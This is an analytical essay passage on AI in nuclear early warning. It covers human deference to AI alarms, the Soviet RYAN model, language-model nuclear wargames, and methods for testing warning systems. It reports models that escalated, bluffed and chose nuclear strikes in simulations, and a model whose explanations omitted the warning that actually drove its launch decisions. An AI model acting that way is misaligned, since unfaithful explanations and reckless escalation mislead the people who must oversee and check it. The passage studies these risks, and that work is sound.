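The participants arguably behaved reasonably. They had at most about four seconds for each indicator, they believed that the AI had special training, and it had been right all four times. If a participant began by treating every possible level of accuracy as equally likely, then after four successes the probability that the AI would be right next time was 5/6, or 83%. If it had been wrong on one of the four, the probability would have been 4/6, or 67%.

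Suppose also that the participant's own reading of the indicators is right 70% of the time, that she and the AI make errors independently, and that the chance of an attack was 50% beforehand. When they disagree, the AI with the flawless record is 68% likely to be right, while the AI that has failed once is only 46% likely to be right. A reasonable person could therefore trust the flawless AI over herself but trust herself over the one that has failed, which is roughly the pattern Tao found.

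However, those assumptions are too favourable to the AI. It used only the 25 indicators that participants could also read, so its warning contained no new facts about North Korea. It could outperform a participant only by weighing the same facts better, and it was likely to share some of the participant's errors.

The AI's four successes also appear to have come in crises where its assessment fitted the indicators, so they are not evidence that it would be right when it contradicted them. An operator deciding whether to believe an alarm that nothing else supports needs to know how often the system was right in earlier disagreements. If it was right in most of them, under similar conditions, she has a good reason to follow it.

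A run of four correct reports is also very short. A system that was wrong half the time would be right four times in a row in about one case out of 16. An agency would need 59 correct reports in a row to be 95% confident that the system's error rate was below 5%, and those reports would have to resemble the one it was now judging.

The charge of bias is fair in this experiment, but it wouldn't necessarily apply to an officer who followed a real warning system, because the system might use evidence that she lacks.

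### Believing the AI and launching because of it

The number of launches also depended on how sure participants wanted to be before launching. Tao estimates that they became willing to strike when they put the chance of an enemy launch at about 61%. By the earlier formula for decision thresholds, this means they treated an unnecessary nuclear strike as only about 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike before a real attack. A participant who required 95% certainty could have fully accepted the AI's 67% figure and still refused to launch.

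A threshold of 61% for a first strike seems reckless when the alternative may be peace, even though a first strike might prevent some enemy launches, which could justify a lower threshold than for retaliation. Much of the danger in the experiment therefore came from the participants' readiness to act, and training that dealt only with trust in AI would not change that.

Tao had no group with a human adviser, so it is also unclear whether the effect depended on the adviser being a machine. People might have been just as impressed by an analyst who had been right four times. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, a well-tested human had more influence than a well-tested AI. If the same were true in a warning centre, replacing the AI with a confident officer would not make a false alarm less dangerous.

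*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, compared human and robot advisers on moral dilemmas. Participants often questioned whether the robot understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". None mentioned following it blindly. But people can't always tell what has influenced them, so these comments are weaker evidence than a count of changed decisions. People may also be willing to let a machine assess a threat but refuse its advice on whom to kill.

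*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a nuclear-crisis workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a think tank. It reports that groups readily accepted the AI's output when it matched their expectations and tended to disregard it when it didn't. One participant said that the output "confirmed what we were already thinking".

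These were discussions rather than measurements, so they don't refute Tao's result. But they show why it would be a mistake to sort people into those who trust machines and those who don't. The same group could immediately accept a false alarm when it expects an attack and dismiss a real one in a calm week.

### Training people by letting the machine fail

Tao sees the low launch rate after one failure as evidence for a kind of inoculation. After watching the AI make a serious mistake, the participants went back to judging the indicators for themselves. Tao recommends that military operators get similar experience in training. The result is encouraging, but with so few participants, the launch rate in this group could still be about 13 percentage points higher than without any AI.

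The AI failed in much the same way in training and in the test, reporting a high risk while the indicators showed a low one. Participants may have learned to recognise that particular mistake, which would be useful, but they might not recognise a different one, such as failing to detect a real attack.

The more serious problem is that the final crisis was always a false alarm. Refusing to believe the AI was always the right answer, so the experiment could not distinguish better judgement from general distrust. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who see an algorithm err may abandon it even when it is more accurate than they are. What Tao calls inoculation could be the same reaction, which helped here because the alarm was false.

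To test whether seeing an AI fail improves people's judgement, researchers would need to add a crisis in which the indicators look safe, the AI reports an attack, and the attack is real. If participants who had seen an earlier failure accepted most true warnings and rejected most false ones, the training would have improved their judgement. If they rejected both, it would only have led them to miss real attacks instead of believing false alarms. The AI would also need some evidence that the participants lacked, because otherwise they could tell the two crises apart only by trusting it.

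An agency that used this kind of training would have to decide how often the machine should fail. If it failed in one exercise out of four, operators might come to expect a quarter of its reports to be wrong, which may be far from the true rate. Alarms are much more likely to be true in a crisis than on a quiet day, so exercises set in both conditions would teach operators to consider the circumstances as well as the machine's past performance.

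Telling people about a machine's weaknesses is probably not enough to stop them following it when it is wrong. Skitka's students knew their aid was unreliable, and even thought it less reliable than it was, but most still followed several of its wrong instructions. Tao's participants saw a failure and then learned that it had been one. That feedback may explain the difference, but the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

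### When the machine displays its reasoning

Many language models now generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they give an answer. Products often show users these steps or a summary. A warning system could do the same, and an officer might then find an error she would have missed if she had seen only a number. But she might also believe a false alarm more readily because the reasoning sounded careful.

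Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that there is a serious risk of users deferring to a system because of the reasoning it displays. Words such as "I reconsidered the evidence" resemble human thought, so users may see the system as a capable reasoner. If they also think it knows more than they do, they have a reason to defer to it. The displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer, in which case users would learn little about whether the answer is sound by checking them.

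Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking models to explain their outputs, which goes further than their evidence supports. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. The most worrying finding they cite is that even an explanation with random content can make people trust an AI.

Some of Tao's results support their concern about misleading explanations. In five of the nine runs in which GPT-3.5 launched, its explanation omitted the AI's warning and cited dangerous-looking early-warning data instead, although the model had never launched on the same data without the warning. An officer who read that explanation would have rechecked the indicators and overlooked the advice that had almost certainly changed the decision.

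An explanation can be useful if it gives the officer something to check. If the system reports that "two satellites detected launches from this base at 2:14", she can call the satellites' operators, whereas she can only agree or disagree with "the pattern is consistent with preparations for an attack". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to verify the machine's output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

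Researchers could use both true and false alarms to test the effect of showing officers the system's reasoning, as with training by failure. If officers who saw the reasoning accepted more alarms of both kinds, the reasoning would have made them more deferential but no better at telling which alarms were real.

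## Systems that judge an enemy's intentions

The AI in Tao's simulated crisis estimated whether North Korea would launch missiles, rather than reporting missiles already in the air. Such an estimate is a judgement about what a few people intend. The best-documented attempt to automate this kind of judgement, a Soviet programme of the 1980s, went badly wrong.

### Why an intention is harder to find than a missile

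A launched missile is hot, follows a predictable path and shows up on more than one kind of sensor. Sensors cannot detect an intention, because it is not a physical object. The intention may not exist yet, because leaders often prepare for a war before deciding whether to start one, and they can change their minds.

The system has to rely on indicators, such as troops leaving their barracks, and most of these have innocent explanations. If troops leave their barracks in 90% of the months before an attack and in 60% of other months, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, compared with 9,900 for the satellite alarm in the earlier example. It would take about 23 independent indicators of this strength to match that alarm. Indicators are rarely independent, because a single military exercise can move troops, fill radio channels and keep officials working late.

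As with bail decisions, acting on a prediction can make it hard to tell whether the prediction was right. Raising the alert level may also frighten the enemy into preparing for war, and the system will then detect the preparations and report that the danger has grown.

States still try to judge intentions, because a correct judgement would give them days of warning instead of minutes. In 1983 Soviet planners calculated that the new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, estimated that NATO would need seven to ten days between a preliminary decision to attack and the strike itself, so it told its officers to look for signs of that decision. The fear of the missile rested partly on an overestimate of its range. Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres, but it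 was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow.

### How the KGB built the RYAN model

These figures come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. RYAN, which the Board calls VRYAN, takes its name from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. It began as a computer model, and in 1981 it also became a worldwide search for signs of an attack.

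The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s, then told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model. About 200 employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The database held some 40,000 weighted elements. The Board never saw the list but heard that it reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War.

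The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts considered the country safe at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

The model measured strength, and KGB analysts inferred intention from it by assuming that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. More data could make the model's score more accurate, but it could not show whether that assumption was true.

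The score may have been about right. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their objectives required. But a country can be vulnerable without its enemy planning to attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, which was some evidence against the KGB's assumption.

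*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study of the period, finds that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced RYAN. A single war can suggest which factors matter, but it provides almost no data for setting 40,000 weights.

### Officers who reported what they did not believe

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. The KGB hurriedly drew up a list of things for its officers abroad to watch, including movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. It later added banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

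From February 1983, offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. This was a good rule in principle, since finding nothing is also evidence, but such a rule works only if officers feel free to report that they have found nothing.

In London, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still sent whatever matched the list. One report described a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the office sent a top-priority cable, based on a British newspaper story, about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The KGB customarily left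 out specific sources, so headquarters could easily mistake a news item for secret intelligence.

The Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' fear produced more reports and the reports increased the fear. This effect could be strong even if headquarters gave each report little weight. If officers send a report whether or not an attack is coming, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing. But suppose headquarters thinks each report is 1.1 times as probable if an attack is coming. If its initial estimate of the chance of an attack was one in a million, 100 reports would raise it to 1.4%, and 200 would raise it to more than 99%.

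Ukraine's defense AI chief argues that the system with more data and a better understanding of it will gain the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). The understanding is essential. RYAN had plenty of data, but the London reports would have looked much the same whether or not NATO was planning to attack. The officers' own opinion was arguably the most useful evidence in the office, but no item on the list required them to report it.

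Much of the detail about the officers concerns London. The Board's sources included Oleg Gordievsky, who had been second in command there before he defected to Britain. Offices elsewhere may have been less sceptical, and people who took part in a discredited programme have a reason to say they never believed in it.

### How Moscow read the score in 1983

The Board gives no score for 1983, so its report doesn't show how close the score came to 40 in that tense autumn. Below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security, but it is unclear what would have happened next. The report contains a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked within a few weeks, but censors have blacked out the source of that claim.

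There is evidence against that claim. The model was apparently not tied to any military plans, and the Board found no sign that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* claims in its headline that the program helped Soviet leaders decide when to launch a nuclear war, which goes further than the Board did. The Board did suspect that Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, took a number from a computer seriously.

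The most dangerous moment may have been Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet planners had long expected a real attack to begin under cover of an exercise, and rehearsing a nuclear release produces many of the same signs as a real one. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe to check for signs of an impending nuclear attack. The alert apparently ended by 11 November. The Board does not attribute any of these steps to the RYAN score.

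American officers running the exercise saw signs of the Soviet alert and did not respond, which the Board thinks reduced the danger. But it says they made that choice on instinct, since nobody had told them what a Soviet alert might mean.

American analysts may have made the opposite mistake to the KGB's. In 1984 they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war, and the Board found this far too confident. A CIA analysis from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, held that Moscow was "playing up" the danger, and *A Cold War Conundrum* also finds that the Kremlin exploited the scare at home. But the National Security Archive (2015) concludes that the scare was real. Leaders can exaggerate a fear that they also feel, so both sides may be partly right. People who have had decades to study the documents still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed,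 so a warning system working from live data is unlikely to determine an enemy's beliefs with certainty.

The Board wanted analysts in such cases to set out each plausible explanation, with a rough probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it, instead of looking for a single conclusion. In 1984 an analyst could have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation for the Soviet behaviour and still advised against provocative exercises, because being wrong could have led to war. A decision threshold requires the same separation of belief from action.

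RYAN lost its urgency when the expected attack did not come. In January 1985 a visitor from the London office tried to discuss it with a senior colleague in Moscow, who answered with a swear word. Yet in 1989 the KGB still ranked RYAN third among its collection priorities. The years without an attack had not refuted the prediction, because an attack could always come later.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

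A language model can read speeches, newspapers and intelligence reports without 200 people to enter the data, and it can also recommend a response. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate simplified, imaginary conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

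*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reports a larger test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, the model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could bluff.

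The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne showed the models only descriptions of the options but gave each one a number for scoring. Major conventional operations counted as 80, for example, and nuclear posturing as 175. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The opponent was shown the action without any sign that it was unintended.

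| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias in forecasting the opponent | 6 points too aggressive | 55 points too aggressive | 43 points too restrained |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher (threats of strategic nuclear attack) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1,000 (full nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last three rows give shares of each model's games. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars were accidents in which the simulation raised a less extreme choice to 1,000. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

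The most widely reported result is that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The paper gives that percentage both for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling (alerts, posturing and demonstrations) and for games with "tactical nuclear use", which Payne defines as an action scored at 450 or higher. Each figure corresponds to 20 of 21 games.

The 95% figure for nuclear use probably includes some games in which the models only threatened a nuclear attack. A threat of strategic nuclear attack scores 850 and a final warning 950, both above 450, though neither involves firing a weapon. In one game Claude justified such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". A game whose highest score came from a threat would count towards the 95% even if nobody had fired a weapon, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. The models clearly did choose nuclear strikes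 in some games, which is worrying even if the true figure is lower.

### Misjudging the threat and being too ready to use force

An adviser might recommend a strike because it overestimates the danger or because it has a low threshold for using force. Better intelligence could correct an overestimate but not a low threshold. Payne's design helps to distinguish the two because the models made their forecasts before they acted.

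Claude threatened strategic nuclear attack more often than either of the other models, even though its forecasts were almost unbiased on average. An exaggerated view of its opponents therefore can't explain most of its aggression. In one game it wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated to 850 on the same turn. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

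Large errors in opposite directions can average out to a small bias. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were wrong by 85 points on average, almost the distance between major conventional operations and nuclear posturing.

Some of the worst errors came from trusting an opponent's record. In one game GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose a nuclear campaign. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out. In another game Gemini wrote that such empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat. RYAN erred the other way, leading people to expect an attack that nobody was planning. A system that learns an enemy's intentions from past behaviour is likely to make Gemini's mistake, because a surprise attack is a departure from that behaviour.

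### What a game without real stakes can show

A low threshold for force may be a sensible response to a game's rules. Nobody dies in a game, so a mistaken nuclear launch does no more harm than losing. Payne's games also rewarded gaining territory, and some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. The results can't show how likely a model would be to recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

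Games are better at showing whether advice is consistent. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline, but in only one of six without. If a deadline alone can change a model's advice this much, officials could get a different recommendation merely by describing the same crisis as more urgent. The evidence is only suggestive, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and something else in those scenarios may have caused the change.

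The accuracy of the forecasts can also be partly measured, because the simulation records what the opponent did next. But the opponents were other language models, and skill at predicting them may not carry over to predicting governments. Payne had no human players either, so his results don't show whether officials would have forecast better or used less force. He argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers compare them with how people reason, and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But a model that only gives advice could still influence the people who decide.

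### Predicting attacks before launch in 2026

Militaries are already using or seeking AI that looks for an attack before it begins. Among publicly known cases, Israel has gone furthest. According to Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn*, Israel's alert system in the 2026 war with Iran drew on about 60,000 flight paths of missiles and drones launched at the country since October 2023. The system processes data during launches and "sometimes even before they occur", then recommends which alert to issue, to whom and when. The Israeli company Elbit makes SkEye, which watches up to 80 square kilometres from a drone and flags preparations for a missile launch.

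Israel's task is much easier than RYAN's was. The war had already started, so the base rate of launches was high. Cameras can record a missile being prepared. Sending civilians to shelters does little harm if the prediction is false. It also doesn't stop the launch, so the military soon learns whether the prediction was right.

However, the article relies on a former air-defence commander and a company executive, and gives no error rates. All 60,000 flight paths come from actual launches. They should help the system predict where a missile will land, but to predict whether a launch will happen, it would also need examples of preparations that did not end in a launch.

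Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a Pentagon request for broader software that would combine radar, satellite images and secret intelligence reports to reveal "predictive threat behaviors". It should display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would include confidence scores and could feed automated processes as well as human analysts. Contractors must show that their products are faster and more accurate than existing systems, but the request doesn't show that anyone can meet these requirements.

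Combining radar and intelligence reports in one score could leave an operator unsure how to verify an alert. An alert with 80% confidence might mean that a radar has probably detected a missile, or that an enemy's behaviour resembles preparations for an attack. The operator would need to check these in very different ways.

Responding by force would bring back RYAN's most dangerous feature. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* examines "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. Drawing on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, it reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what to disable to prevent it. It warns that this could lead to pre-emptive strikes. The article documents plans and uses but not accuracy, which would be very hard to establish after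 a strike. If a state destroys a launcher because a model predicted an attack, nobody can observe whether the crew would have fired, and any retaliation may look like proof that the model was right.

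## How to tell a working system from a faulty one

Reports of physical events are easier to check than predictions of an attack. Engineers can test the system between alarms, and officers can compare sources during one. Testing beforehand matters because an officer with ten minutes to decide has no time to find out how often sunlight triggers a false report of a rocket.

### Tests on known launches

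Rockets take off often, and governments announce many of the launches, so engineers can use them to test the system. They can record whether it detected each launch, how quickly, and whether it projected the right path. They also need to test it on harmless events such as wildfires, because a system that classified every heat source as a missile would pass a test made up only of launches.

If the system detects 300 launches in a row, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. But most known launches involve one rocket on an ordinary day, while an attack might involve hundreds of missiles, along with jamming and damaged sensors. Borning argues that the worst problems come from circumstances that designers didn't anticipate and so didn't test for. To test a nuclear command system completely, a state would need to go through many periods of high alert, which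 would be far too dangerous.

Test results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Borning cites an estimate that 20% to 50% of software fixes introduce a new error. Even at the lower figure, ten fixes would have an 89% chance of introducing at least one new error. Engineers should therefore rerun the old tests after every change, including any retraining of a machine-learning model.

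Engineers need a separate machine for testing, as NORAD learned in November 1979. According to GAO, the test centre that NORAD then built was functionally equivalent to the live system, which had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Engineers could test the copy to its limits without putting the live missile-warning computers at risk.

### A log of false alarms

A log of equipment errors could have helped NORAD in early June 1980, but it did not have one. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reports that NORAD had begun a technical investigation after the first false display on 28 May. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed the same figure as the first, 2,020 missiles. A real attack could involve almost any number, so a match with a logged false figure would have pointed strongly to the same fault.

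For each alarm, the log should record what the display showed, what caused the alarm, how long people took to find the cause, and which software version was running. The agency can then roughly estimate the false alarm rate needed for Bayes' rule. NORAD's own guess of two or three equipment errors a year would give about 25 in a decade, and chance alone could make that count 40% too high or too low.

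The log is still needed after a fault is repaired. Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but that false events were still occurring.

### Calibration and the conditions it depends on

An agency can check calibration by collecting the reports in which the system stated about 90% confidence and counting how many were right. Out of 100 such reports, a well-calibrated system would usually get between 84 and 96 right. Higher confidence takes much longer to verify. Engineers would need about 3,000 correct alarms in a row to be 95% sure that a system's alarms were right at least 99.9% of the time. The Thule radar was new in 1960, so the 99.9% certainty of its moonrise alarm can't have come from a record like that.

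A system can also lose its calibration when circumstances change. Suppose engineers train a model on an archive in which half the heat sources are rockets, and when the model reports a 90% chance of a rocket, it is right 90% of the time. If only one heat source in 1,000 is a rocket once the model is in service, the same reports will be right less than 1% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. Engineers can correct for this only if they know the new base rate.

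Test results should state the range of conditions tested, such as missile types, regions, seasons, sun angles, and the number of objects in flight at once. When an alarm sounds, the officer can then check whether current conditions fall within that range. The range has to come from tests rather than design documents. Borning points out that even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would not have helped in 1960, because the specification left out the moon.

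The Federation of American Scientists recommends explicit metrics for any proposal to add AI to nuclear command. It also wants the government to compare each proposal with other options, such as a simpler technical upgrade or a change in doctrine. The comparison is sensible because a new model may score well in tests and still be no better than a cheaper fix that engineers understand.

### The first minutes of an alarm

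The quickest checks detect broken parts. In a self-test, a computer processes an input with a known answer and checks that its output matches. Engineers can also use a cyclic redundancy check to detect errors in messages. The sending computer calculates a number from the message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the numbers differ, the message changed on the way.

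NORAD added this check after June 1980. The check can't detect a fault that alters the message before the sender calculates the number, because the number will match the false message. NORAD therefore also added software that followed each message through its preparation, to ensure that what went out reflected what had gone in. According to Hart and Goldwater, an alert would also go off in NORAD's own command post if the system sent a message giving numbers of attacking missiles.

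The officer can also compare the processed display with the raw sensor data. If the display shows 200 missiles and the sensors have detected none, the error is probably somewhere between the two. The check takes little time and does not require her to understand the fault. It won't help if the sensor has mistaken something else for a missile, because the raw data will contain the same mistake.

Automation can make this comparison harder. Borning warned in 1987 that as computers merged more data, people would have less time to check the results, and that the computers would typically not indicate when they had exceeded their limits. If an AI system draws on thousands of sources, its raw data may be too much for anyone to take in at a glance. Its designers could at least display the few raw readings that contributed most to the alarm.

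Another quick check is to call the other command posts, although different displays don't always mean a fault. Bowsher told Congress that NORAD's computers and those of the other three main posts processed data differently, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later.

When all warning posts run the same software, a disagreement between them is a clearer sign of a fault, but their agreement is less reassuring because the software will repeat the same mistake everywhere. It is better to compare systems that are deliberately different. After the alarm of 6 June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which was unlikely to share the fault.

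Hart and Goldwater also wanted one group of people to judge whether an attack was under way and another to decide on the response. A commander who must get bombers off the ground has good reason to act on weak evidence, and that readiness to act could easily bias his judgement of the evidence.

Officers need to practise even the simplest checks. Borning retells a story about General Paul Wagoner, then in charge of NORAD's combat operations, who picked up a special telephone to show a visitor its direct link to the Pentagon, but nothing happened. Wagoner later explained that he hadn't known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

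### Infrared, radar and shared causes of failure

An independent channel works best when it relies on different physics from the first. Infrared satellites detect a rocket's heat, while radar detects echoes. Sunlight on clouds can imitate that heat but returns no missile-like echo, and the moon returns an echo but does not resemble a burning motor. Hart and Goldwater call this cross-check a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system.

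It also lets officers make a testable prediction. Hart and Goldwater explain that in a real attack, satellites should detect the missiles shortly after launch, coastal radars should detect any launched from submarines within minutes, and the northern radars should detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later.

The time at which a radar can first detect a missile depends on the missile's height and distance. A missile 100 kilometres up is above the horizon only for radars within about 1,100 kilometres, but at 1,000 kilometres up it is above the horizon for radars up to 3,400 kilometres away. A computer can use satellite data on the launch point and path to work out when a particular radar must detect the missile if it is real.

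The officer should write down in advance the minute by which radar would show a real missile. Otherwise, a frightened officer could keep extending the deadline, and one who had already dismissed the alarm could stop looking too soon. If that minute passes and a working radar shows nothing, the officer has strong evidence that the alarm is false.

Satellites offer a convenient test of whether a radar is working, since their orbits are predictable and there are many of them. NORAD was already tracking more than 4,000 objects in space in 1981, according to GAO. If the radar still shows satellites passing when they should, it can probably still detect objects, at least in that direction.

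Sensors that use different physics can still fail for the same reason. The northern radars sent their data only to NORAD, so a fault in NORAD's computers could have corrupted both the radar and the satellite data. The computers also shared a power supply. Bowsher reported that when commercial power failed, they usually had no power for five or six minutes, until the secondary source came on. That could be most of the warning time for a missile from a nearby submarine.

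In 1975 a fire in a single cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama disabled a large number of backup safety systems. Borning concludes from this that people should be sceptical of calculations that reach a tiny probability of failure by assuming that the systems fail independently.

Some proposals would give up the second kind of sensor to save time. Borning criticises a plan by the physicist Richard Garwin to launch about 50 missiles on the evidence of several infrared satellites, without waiting for radar. Satellites at different angles would provide some check on one another, because they would probably not all catch the same reflection of sunlight, but a decoy that burned like a rocket motor could fool them all.

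Even together, satellites and radar can't show a missile's purpose, so officers also need a different kind of source, such as launch notices or a hotline.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A machine-learning model needs a further check, because it will sort almost anything into one of the categories it knows. A model that has learned only to tell missiles from forest fires has no category for a burning gas well. Engineers therefore add methods meant to detect inputs unlike the training data.

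The most common methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs use the model's own confidence, on the assumption that it will be lower for those inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 image-recognition models. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

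A model's confidence concerns only the choice among its own categories. If a gas fire has the features that separate missiles from forest fires, the model can be almost certain that it is a missile. Conversely, models are often unsure about familiar images that contain several objects. Confidence can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary cases but misleading on strange ones, where an operator would most like to rely on it.

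Other methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They fail when the model never learned the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a small model on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The method's score was equivalent to picking the dog out of a pair of images 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Engineers can also add a category for "anything else", but it works only for things that resemble the examples in it. In one experiment, a model was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of everything else. It then identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Larger models with more training data did better, though they improved slowly. Even with the largest model, no method using its features could bring the error on a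 hard test down to 5%.

These experiments mostly used photographs, so the 60% figure may not apply to a missile detector. The detector's engineers can also use physical limits, for instance by rejecting a track that moves in a way no missile could. But the detector's failures would have the same cause.

A detector that flags inputs unlike the training data is still useful even if it misses most of them. Suppose one alarm in ten comes from such an input, and the detector flags 40% of those alarms and 5% of the rest. A flag raises the chance that the input is unfamiliar from 10% to 47%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to 7%. The officer should take a flag seriously, but its absence should reassure her only slightly.

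### Why two models can repeat one error

Engineers can also train several models separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of possible error. This catches errors caused by chance in training, such as each model's random starting settings, but is much worse at catching errors caused by the data.

Suppose that every missile in an archive burns brightly with little smoke, while every fire is smoky. Two models of different designs could both learn to classify any bright, smokeless heat source as a missile. Both would then misclassify a gas flare as a missile with high confidence, because the archive has no examples of bright, smokeless sources that aren't missiles. More data of the same kind would not help. Li and colleagues found that one measure of a model's uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the amount of familiar data grew, and they argue that comparing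 several models has the same weakness.

Language models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An agency that bought the two best models might therefore get less independence than it expected.

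Kim and colleagues also found that using one model's answers to grade other models inflated the scores of those less accurate than the grading model, because shared errors counted as correct. An agency should score its models against known outcomes instead.

The 60% figure doesn't translate directly to a warning system. When the only answers are "attack" and "no attack", two models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to this because it used 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

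That probably overstates how much the models share weaknesses. If two independent forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points in the same direction simply because they forecast the same event. The paper also notes signs that some answers were in the models' training data. This also affects calibration tests, since a model may give a confident forecast of an old event because its training data included the result. Engineers should test a model on events that happened after its training ended.

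*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Ali looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which could happen if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When Ali moved the answers to different letters, the pattern followed the letters.

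Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured could come from a shared habit of guessing "A". That probably does not explain the agreement among the most accurate models, which presumably guess less. Ali also found that one model's answers tended to be right or wrong together when every question in a run used the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's chance choices) or the same examples in the prompt. Engineers who test a model with only one prompt may therefore mistake the prompt's effect for a lack of knowledge.

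A second model can still help, but probably less than multiplying the two error rates would imply. If two models each raise a false alarm on one harmless input in 100, and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same input once in 10,000 inputs. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, this will happen once in 200. The agency would gain more independence by giving the second model different sensors than by buying it from a different company.

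### Which check finds which error

Each check works better against some kinds of error than others.

| Check | Failed component | Unforeseen input | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on known launches | Often | Only if the tests include something similar | Rarely |
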